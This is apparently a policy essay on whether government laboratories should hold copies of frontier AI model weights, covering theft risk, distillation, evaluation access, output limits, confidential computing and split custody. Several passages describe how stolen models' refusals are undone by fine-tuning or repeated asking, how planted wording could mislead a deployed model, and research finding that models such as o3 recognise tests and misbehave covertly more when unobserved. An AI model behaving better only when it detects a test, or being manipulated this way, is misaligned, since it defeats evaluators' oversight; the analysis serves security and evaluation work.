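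The supply of new models is harder to deal with. No new smallpox arrived after the last natural case in 1977, so a laboratory that gave up its stock had no more to give up later. A laboratory that deletes one frontier model will want the next one a few months later. A removal programme as slow as Livermore's would still be removing models that nobody wanted to steal any more. Cutting the number of holders of weights therefore mostly means deciding who receives the next release. Unlike live smallpox, old copies do at least lose value with age.

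### Why keep more than one holder?

A second storage site is useful as insurance only if it can keep its stock intact. The WHO wanted its reserve of smallpox vaccine in two countries in case one site burned down or flooded, so in 1981 it set up depots in Geneva and New Delhi. The refrigeration in New Delhi never worked properly, with temperatures swinging between −10 and +10 °C, and heavy rain then flooded the depot. The vaccine survived, but in 1984 the WHO moved it all to Geneva. After failing to find another country, it split the stock between Geneva and Lausanne, about 60 kilometres apart.

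Continuity is a weak reason for giving a laboratory its own copy of the weights. The developer already keeps several copies and could send the file again if the laboratory's storage failed. The vaccine reserve also protected people, and stealing it would have endangered nobody, so having a second reserve risked much less.

Distrust of a sole custodian is a better reason. South Africa kept its smallpox virus until 1983 partly because it was politically isolated and feared it would struggle to diagnose a suspected case without the virus. The British virologist Keith Dumbell solved the problem by supplying cloned fragments of the virus's DNA, which can't cause infection but are good enough for diagnosis. South Africa then destroyed the live virus.

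The US government has a similar worry about AI developers. A weapons laboratory that depended on a company's servers could lose access to its model during a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. A local copy prevents that. A contract that guarantees service might also prevent it, with less proliferation risk, but not on an isolated network, which can't reach the company's servers.

Rivalry may also help explain why the smallpox virus ended up in two places rather than one. Atlanta and Moscow were on opposite sides of the Cold War, and neither government would probably have left the only stock with the other. Both countries still have it. In 1986 an expert committee recommended destroying the remaining virus, and in 1996 the WHO's member states set a date of June 1999 for doing so, but according to the WHO they have kept it for research ever since.

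Most of the laboratories that readily gave up their smallpox virus had no use for it. A weapons laboratory that runs a model every day is more like the laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow, which kept their stocks, so a developer that wants it to give up the weights later would do well to agree on a deletion date before sending them.

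## How much harm would one more stolen copy do?

The risk from each site is the chance that its copy is stolen times the harm the theft would do. A site with a 2% yearly chance of theft carries the same risk as a site with a 0.2% chance whose copy would do ten times the harm. The harm depends mostly on how much better the stolen model is than anything the thief could get without stealing, and on how long that advantage lasts.

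### What a thief gains

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

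A developer can monitor a model it hosts for misuse, screen requests with separate programs called classifiers, and ban customers. These controls don't work on a model whose weights are public, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, and they don't work on a stolen one either. A stolen copy does keep its refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, because that training changes the weights themselves. But a thief can undo it by training the model a little more on examples of compliance, and AISI says that this kind of safeguard is often easy to reverse. AISI's testers hardly needed to reverse it in the open-weight models they tried. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they asked again a few times.

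The thief can also build on the model, for example by training it further on a private collection of software flaws, or use it to teach another model. A customer doing such teaching usually sees only the model's text, while someone with a copy can read the probability it gives to every possible next token, which is much more informative for training. The weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026).

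A stolen copy could also help a thief attack the legitimate copies. If the Pentagon runs a model on a classified network, a foreign intelligence service with the same weights could search in private for wording that misleads the model, then plant that wording in documents the Pentagon's copy is likely to process. This danger lasts as long as the Pentagon keeps using the model, even if better models are free by then.

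### What the thief still needs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research. The thief does need hardware to run them. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, but the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, so the thief would need at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, the two servers would cost about $1,900 a day, which a criminal gang could afford.

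The thief also needs software to spread the model across the chips, and a *harness*, the program that lets a model run commands and use other tools. Free versions of both exist, but they may not suit an unusual architecture, and the model may perform worse than on the developer's own systems.

The amount of hardware thieves need depends on what they want to do with the model. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated network attack used up to 100 million tokens and cost about $85 at the advertised prices of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would cost $85,000. Thieves might pay less, since the price presumably includes a profit, or more if their software is inefficient. Serving millions of customers would take whole data centres. A shortage of chips would therefore hold back a company that wanted to sell access to the stolen model much more than a hacking unit that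 wanted to use it.

### Do rivals catch up anyway?

If a free model will match the stolen one within months, the theft only gives the thief those capabilities a few months early. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

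That test sets a low bar for open-weight models, which count as having caught up if they beat the closed model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also put the gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

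AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It tested two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both were further behind on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier when it was released, so the four-to-seven-month range fits only GLM-5.2 on both tests.

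Suppose an open-weight model matches the stolen one *L* months after its release, and the theft happens *s* months after release. Then

head start = L − s

or zero if *s* is larger than *L*. With a lag of four months and a theft after three, the thief gains one month. So the argument that rivals catch up is a good one for a model that has been on sale for a while. A free release may even do wider damage than the theft did, because criminals can download it, while a spy agency would probably have kept the stolen copy to itself.

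The argument that a stolen copy adds little harm because open-weight models soon catch up is weaker if the theft happens in the week of release. AISI treats the lag before they catch up as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. A thief who gets the model at once takes away all of that time. If a custodian regularly receives new models, an intruder who stays hidden in its network can take each one as it arrives, and defenders lose their head start each time.

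### Models withheld because they are dangerous

The average lag is least informative about the models that most worry governments. Epoch can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and it notes that leading developers don't always release their most capable models. Its four-month figure therefore mainly measures the lag behind models that companies sell.

Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models and make the gap on private benchmarks look too large. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a lag of about seven months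 on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

A lag in months also measures only how long ago a closed model reached the level that open-weight models have reached now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on another index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and open-weight models could take much longer than 3.4 months to gain the next nine points.

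This matters most after a sudden jump in ability. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but got no further, while Mythos Preview sometimes finished all 32 steps. An attacker gains much less from completing a third of an attack than from completing all of it, so a moderate difference in average score can make a very large difference in harm.

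In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, suggested that open-weight models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). On that estimate, a thief who took Mythos Preview in April would have kept an advantage over people using open-weight models until between September and November. If the true lag for such a model is a year, rather than the four months in the earlier example, a theft after three months gives a head start of nine months instead of one.

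### How theft compares with distillation

Rivals can also take much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI warned about this on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development.

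The advisory is an accusation by one side in a rivalry, and its dates don't quite fit. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. The agencies may have been imprecise about the dates, and the general charge could still be right.

A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher. In an April memo, the White House's science office wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Defense One (2026). The distilling company also has to pay for chips, engineers and a training run. Stealing the weights would therefore give it whatever performance the imitation lacks and save the time needed to train one. Safeguards matter less to the comparison because distillers can leave them out too, as the same memo warned, according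 to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Developers can fight distillation while it is happening. The agencies suggest looking for accounts that run around the clock and quietly giving suspects altered answers or a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These measures don't affect someone who distils from a stolen copy.

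Distillation also weakens the claim that rivals will catch up anyway. Z.AI makes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models AISI tested. According to the agencies, it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. If the agencies are right about how much the Chinese companies rely on distillation, open-weight models stay close behind closed ones partly because developers sell access to the closed ones. A model that its developer keeps from the public is much harder to distil, so rivals should take longer to match it, and stealing it would give them something they couldn't buy.

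### How theft compares with stealing research methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study a third kind of loss, the theft of *algorithmic insights*, meaning the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. A rival that stole a year's worth of techniques could therefore train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power, and could reuse those techniques in later models.

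The computing power spent on frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year. With better techniques included, effective computing power grows more than tenfold a year, while the stolen weights stay the same.

Training techniques are useful only to someone with the resources to train a model. A gang with two rented servers could run stolen weights but could only sell a training recipe. A well-funded state programme might prefer the recipe. Stealing both would do the most harm, since the thief could use the model straight away while learning to build its successor.

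| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Stolen research methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | The model at full strength | Training material for an imitation | Ways to build better models |
| What the taker still needs | Chips and software to run it | Continued access, and a training programme | Chips, data and engineers to train with |
| How long the advantage lasts | Until other available models match it | Until better models replace the imitation | Weeks for some techniques, several model generations for others |
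| What the developer can do afterwards | Very little | Ban accounts, alter answers | Very little |
| Whether another custodian adds to the danger | Yes | Hardly | Mainly if the custodian also receives code or training details |

A laboratory that only runs a model doesn't need to know how the developer trained it, so most of the research methods can stay with the developer. Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill could change that by letting the Energy Secretary ask for code and training details as well as weights. The Department would then hold material whose theft could help a rival for years.

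### Which model the laboratory holds

The only model Los Alamos has publicly named on Venado is o3. It scores 147.3 on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download from late January 2026, scores 148.2, a tie given the uncertainty. Kimi K2.5's successor reached 151.6 in April. By the middle of 2026, a thief who took o3 would therefore have gained little general ability that wasn't already publicly available. The index is an average, so o3 might still have been better at some particular task, and a foreign intelligence service could have used the stolen copy to plan attacks on the laboratory's own copy. Still, even a laboratory with fairly weak security would have added little to proliferation by holding a model that old. Deliberately choosing an older model can therefore improve safety as much as strengthening security.

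Stealing the newest model gives a longer head start, particularly before its release. Under Executive Order 14409, the government could get access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. Epoch counts its lag from release, so a theft a month before release makes *s* equal to −1 and the head start five months instead of four. The head start is longer still if the partners test the model before the public gets it.

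Government testers may also hold a version with reduced guardrails. CAISI says it frequently receives such versions, but Reuters did not report how much developers remove or whether CAISI gets the files. If it does, someone who stole one would not have to remove the safeguards or risk degrading the model by doing it badly. That would help an unskilled gang quite a lot and a capable state very little. A state would benefit more from getting a model that had not been released.

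A model that a laboratory has trained further on classified documents would be the most harmful to lose, however old it was. Language models can memorise passages of their training text, especially those that appear many times. Someone with a copy could question it unmonitored for months until it repeated them. The head-start formula doesn't cover this harm, because a better free model would make the stolen one obsolete without making its weapons data public, and such data can stay dangerous for decades.

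The size of the weights might stop offering protection too. Engineers often save further training as an *adapter*, a small separate file of adjustments to the original model. An adapter for a model of several terabytes might be only a few gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A thief would still need the original weights to use it, but could steal those from another custodian, or download them if the laboratory had started from an open-weight model.

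Laboratories can avoid most of this danger by keeping the documents in a separate database, from which software fetches relevant passages when someone asks a question. The weights then contain none of the laboratory's secrets, but the model can't learn as much from the collection as a whole. If a laboratory trains on secrets, it should treat the resulting weights as classified. It would then have its own reasons to guard them closely, which it may not have with an off-the-shelf model like o3. But the developer could no longer take the copy back for inspection, and would have to trust the laboratory to delete it.

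## Can government researchers study weights without holding another copy?

Researchers can do nearly all white-box work on the developer's own machines, without receiving a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists the access needed for ten techniques for testing or examining a model. Four need only queries, and another needs the probabilities behind the model's answers. The other five need white-box access, but a researcher can use them all without being able to copy the model's parameters. Copying the weights is the only item in the comparison that requires unrestricted access to them.

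### Which studies need more than queries

Much of what a government wants to know about a new model is what it can do. AISI tests whether a model can break into a network by giving it a simulated one to attack, which requires only queries. If testers want a version with weaker guardrails, the developer can serve that from its own machines too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should be able to query the system, partly because its answers reflect how it would behave in practice.

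That assumption has become less safe, because recent models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI on o3, the model that Los Alamos runs. When the experimenters removed passages of written reasoning in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers can't edit a model's reasoning in this way.

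A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. Researchers look for this by reading the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can train a *probe*, a simple program that detects a pattern in those numbers, on examples with and without the feature they are looking for. Using probes and a tool that turns activations into words, Anthropic estimated the rate of unwritten test awareness in Mythos Preview at 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model wrote down.

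Researchers can then *steer* the model, changing its activations partway through a computation to see whether the pattern affects behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns linked to test awareness in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. *Gradients*, which measure how a small change in each internal number would alter the output, help a program search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. *Fine-tuning*, a small amount of further training, can bring out dangerous abilities that safety training has only hidden.

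Apollo Research tests models for developers, so it has an interest in arguing for deeper access. Even so, its examples suggest that a government relying on queries alone could mistake good behaviour in a test for good behaviour generally.

A better reason to keep a local copy is that researchers' prompts may be secret. Los Alamos wants to use o3 for classified work, which it can't send to OpenAI's public servers. Government testers whose questions describe real weapons have the same problem. This reason doesn't apply to researchers who want to read activations while the model answers harmless questions.

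### Sending cleared staff to the developer

In the simplest arrangement, government researchers travel to the site where the model is held. They pass a background check, leave their phones outside and work at terminals in a guarded room. The developer's staff review any files the researchers want to take away. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term *clean room* for an isolated environment where people can analyse sensitive information.

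The visitors can read activations, steer the model and fine-tune it. They can also change their plans when they find something surprising, and ask the model's engineers for help. Casper and colleagues expect such visits to be more flexible and efficient than remote access. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

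If the terminals have no working ports and the software has no download function, the visitors can't easily copy the weights. They might still do other damage. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because someone could use it to plant a hidden flaw. A developer can prevent this by giving visitors a temporary working copy on the same servers, and deleting it afterwards instead of putting it into service. (The RUSI study had Google's support and covers private evaluators, not government regulators.)

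Classified test questions make on-site work harder. The developer can't process them on an ordinary company server, so it would need an accredited room with its own isolated machines. That room would hold an additional copy of the weights at a new site, even though the developer remained the custodian.

The developer's staff who maintain the room would also need clearances. OpenAI already had some cleared researchers in January 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. But Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, said in the talk *Security* that the US clearance process is too slow for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens.

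On-site research also relies on the developer's own security. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. That is worrying, but the weights are there whether or not government researchers visit, so a visit adds little to the risk.

### Running experiments through a remote interface

With a remote interface, researchers write an experiment and send it to the developer's servers, which run it and return the results. Casper and colleagues describe one proposal that gives researchers complete access to a mock model, so they can build and debug the experiment there before submitting it to run on the real model.

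A good interface could in principle support all ten techniques, but it supports only what its designers have allowed for, and designing one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure is an open research problem. Interpretability researchers often look at raw data and follow up whatever seems odd, so a week's work could take months if every new idea needs a developer's approval.

The developer has to trust that nobody will steal a researcher's login or find a flaw in the interface. It can reduce both risks with hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically and a log of every experiment. The researchers have to trust that the developer ran their experiment on the right model and returned the true results.

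Researchers who can't download a model's weights may still be able to reconstruct them. A layer of a model multiplies its input numbers by its weights and adds up the products. Someone who sees enough inputs and the corresponding sums can solve for the weights, as with simultaneous equations. Casper and colleagues therefore note that sharing a few weights may be harmless, while sharing certain other outputs could let someone reconstruct many of them. They suggest a process in which the developer can object to a request and someone else decides.

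### What an output limit prevents

Limiting how much data can leave makes copying the weights slow. At 1 gigabyte a day, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and the model would be long obsolete by then. The limit also slows exact reconstruction of the weights from other outputs, because a thief needs to receive at least as much information as the weights contain.

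A thief who first rounded the weights to a quarter of their size, and accepted a slightly worse model, would need only 500 days to copy them. If the thief also controlled 20 accounts, each with its own 1-gigabyte allowance, the transfer would take 25 days. The limit should therefore apply to the whole interface rather than to each account. It should also be enforced in separate hardware, since an intruder who controls the server could switch off a software limit.

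A limit of 1 gigabyte a day does not stop distillation. At about four bytes per token, it allows 250 million tokens out a day, or 7.5 billion in a month. US agencies have accused Chinese developers of training imitations on billions of tokens from American models, so a month's output could be enough to train a useful imitation. A small file, such as an adapter or a list of passwords, could leave in hours or days. The limit also does not stop a technician from walking out with a drive.

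A much tighter limit might not hinder white-box research very much. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token. The activations for one token take up 3.2 megabytes, so 1 gigabyte holds the activations for only about 300 tokens, or half a page of text. Researchers would have to analyse activations on the developer's servers anyway and take away only the results. A finished probe for one layer might be 32 kilobytes.

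With a limit of 10 megabytes a day, a team could export about 300 such probes a day, while exporting the full weights would take almost 550 years. The team could export only 75 million tokens a month, which is far less useful for distillation. The limit would be too tight for exporting full transcripts of a large test, but those could stay on the developer's servers.

### An encrypted copy under the developer's keys

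If researchers have to feed classified material to the model, the developer can send the laboratory an encrypted copy and keep control of the key. Encryption protects the weights in transit and in any forgotten backup. The developer can end the arrangement by refusing to release the key again.

A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and confidential computing is meant to protect them while they are decrypted. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory. It also measures the software that has loaded and signs a statement of the result with a secret key built into the chip. The developer releases the decryption key only if the statement shows that the machine is genuine and running the approved software. This is supposed to keep even the machine's administrators from reading the weights.

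The protection built into processors is much weaker against someone who can open the machine. In 2025 several university teams defeated it in leading Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing $1,000 or less. One team extracted the keys that a processor uses to prove it is genuine, which could let an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The chipmakers replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. A laboratory physically possesses its machines, so it remains a custodian even if the developer holds the key.

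Confidential computing is still useful at a guarded site. An attacker abroad can't attach equipment to a server in New Mexico. A staff member would have to do it in a room with cameras, perhaps with a colleague present if the laboratory enforces two-person control. The remaining risk comes mainly from a few technicians who could be alone with the hardware. The technology gives a developer less assurance in a building where many contractors come and go.

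The approved software also has to restrict the researchers. If they can run any code on the decrypted weights, their code can write the weights to a file. The laboratory would therefore also need an output limit, and the developer would have to approve the research tools in advance.

If the laboratory's machine is air-gapped, it can't contact the developer to ask for a key. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that secure hardware arrangements of this type still require all parties to be online at the same time. A courier could carry the key in on a sealed device that stops working after a set date. The developer would then have to trust the laboratory with the device and couldn't withdraw the key early.

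### Splitting the keys or the weights

Two organisations can share control so that neither can use the copy alone, most easily by splitting the key that decrypts it. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random number, say 52, for the developer and gives the laboratory 55. Adding the two and keeping the last two digits gives 7 again, but someone who has only the 55 learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is equally consistent with it. Real systems use much longer numbers and can require, for example, any three of five holders, so that one lost share doesn't lock everyone out.

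If a key to the weights is split between two holders, and each has an independent 2% chance of losing its share in a year, the chance that a thief gets both is 0.04%. That figure applies only while the weights are in storage. Once the holders combine their shares to run the model, all the weights are on one machine, so a split key gives little protection to a laboratory that runs the model all day and much more to one that uses it for two weeks a year.

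Splitting the weights themselves could also protect them in use. The developer might keep half of the model's layers while the laboratory holds the other half, and the two would exchange activations for every token. This requires a fast connection that an air-gapped network can't have. The laboratory's researchers could also inspect only their own half. A thief with half the layers might be able to train replacements for the rest, presumably for much less than the cost of a new model.

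Weights can be split into shares that look random to each holder, and the holders can compute on those shares without anyone assembling the weights. This is currently far too slow for running a frontier model. Every form of split custody also depends on the holders not conspiring, and any holder whose share is essential can block the research. A government might accept that for a joint evaluation, but not for a tool that a weapons laboratory depends on.

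### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers can avoid adding proliferation risk by studying a model that anyone can download. Argonne National Laboratory offers open-weight models from Google, Meta and OpenAI to scientists at several national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, as Jamison (2026) reported in *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*. Researchers can examine such a model's internals and run it on a classified network without asking its developer, and stealing their copy would give nobody anything they couldn't already download.

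Open models work well for developing methods. A team can build and test a probe or an attack on an open model, then use its limited time with the closed model to apply it. Some findings also carry over directly to closed models. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used white-box methods to develop attacks on open models, then tried them on the closed ones.

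Researchers can use open-weight models in place of closed ones for much of the general research on how models work, but not for an inspection before release. Studying an open-weight model can't establish what a particular closed model knows or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. The substitute is least useful for a model like Mythos Preview, which could do things that no open-weight model could.

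### Conditions for a full laboratory copy

Some work will still need a complete, usable copy of the weights on a classified network. Five conditions would reduce the risk that copy adds, and the developer should get them in writing before transferring the files.

The laboratory could take an older model, which is worth less to a thief. That would rule out testing models before release, but the time needed to transfer a copy makes such testing awkward anyway. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days, or about 21 working days. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations. A laboratory that spent a week moving and checking terabytes of files would have too little time left by that standard. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, so they could hardly have finished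 a transfer in that time.

A fixed term limits both the time a copy is exposed and the number of deliveries. In the earlier made-up example, a laboratory had a 2% yearly chance of theft plus a 0.5% chance at each of six deliveries a year, or about 4.9% in total. One delivery and a six-month stay would reduce that to about 1.5%. The term should end automatically, for instance when a key expires, because people tend to renew an arrangement that nobody has to think about.

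Few people should be able to copy the weights. OpenAI planned to give about 15,000 national laboratory scientists access to its models, according to Engadget, but a laboratory could still limit the number of people who can copy the weights to 20, the maximum under RAND's SL3. Researchers who need activations could use a restricted interface inside the building.

Deletion is easier to verify if the parties prepare for it at the start. The laboratory would store the weights only in encrypted form and record the serial number of every drive. At the end of the term, representatives of both sides would check the drives against the list and watch staff destroy them and the keys. They could also search backups and transfer logs for unrecorded copies. As with the smallpox vials, none of this proves that no other copy exists, but it makes it much less likely that one was left behind by accident.

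Finally, someone could delete a copy of the same model at a less secure site, so that the laboratory's copy replaces it. Of the five conditions, only this one can lower the total risk. Someone would also have to verify the deletion, because a cloud company's promise to delete its files is as hard to check as a laboratory's.

### How the arrangements compare

The table counts only people whose new access would help them copy the closed weights.

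| Arrangement | Copies added | People added | Research permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | None | None | Tests of behaviour and ability |
| Cleared staff at the developer's site | None, or one if classified tests need a separate machine | Few or none with locked-down terminals; more with a separate machine | All white-box methods |
| Remote white-box interface | None | Few or none, if the interface is secure | Most white-box methods, with delays for unusual ones |
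| Laboratory copy under the developer's keys | One | Technicians with physical access while the model runs | White-box methods in approved software, with classified inputs |
| Split key | One, unusable in storage | The same technicians while the model runs | The same |
| Split weights | Part of one | Staff who could reach the laboratory's part | Joint runs, with a view of only part of the model |
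| Open-weight stand-in | None of the closed model | None | Everything, but on a different model |
| Full laboratory copy | One | Administrators, technicians and transfer staff | Everything, including classified inputs |

Researchers studying a closed model with unclassified inputs can do nearly everything through on-site work and a good remote interface that they could do with a full copy. The government could use the interface for routine experiments and send researchers to the site for the rest.

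### Does using the developer's machines compromise independence?

When a government inspects a model on the developer's machines, the developer can see the inspection, including the questions testers ask. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests could train the next version to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. A dishonest developer could also provide a safer version than the one it plans to sell. With its own copy, a government laboratory could test the model in secret and repeat the test a year later.

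Developers can also refuse to cooperate. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times. In the United States, CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary and the office has no permanent legal standing, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware).

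A developer's refusal to give testers access is a serious problem, but moving the weights wouldn't solve it, because a developer that won't give testers a login is unlikely to give them the weights. Congress could require either, and requiring access on the developer's machines would create less risk of theft than requiring the developer to hand over a copy. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors also do much of their work on other people's premises. Their independence depends mainly on legal powers, their own instruments, and rules about who pays them.

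Developers and governments can reduce the risk that training staff learn the secret test questions or that testers are given a different model from the one on sale. The host could appoint what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a *clean team*, people who see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions, and bar them from telling the training staff what the testers asked. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start, and testers could later check it against the version on sale. If they can't inspect that version, they can repeat some of their questions through the public API. An honest update might also change the answers, so a mismatch would justify asking the developer for an explanation but wouldn't prove cheating.

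Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This would make it harder for developers to keep the most revealing tools in-house. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends assessments by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for income. It also criticises Executive Order 14409 for having the director of the NSA both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. Giving a laboratory a copy of the weights would neither make evaluators financially independent of developers nor separate the director's two roles.

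Even a laboratory with its own copy would depend somewhat on the developer. Fine-tuning a frontier model takes code and settings that engineers may have spent months getting right, and a government team without them could waste time or get a misleading result. A project that has to continue through a dispute with the developer may still need a full copy. If that project studies how models work in general, a year-old model will often be enough.
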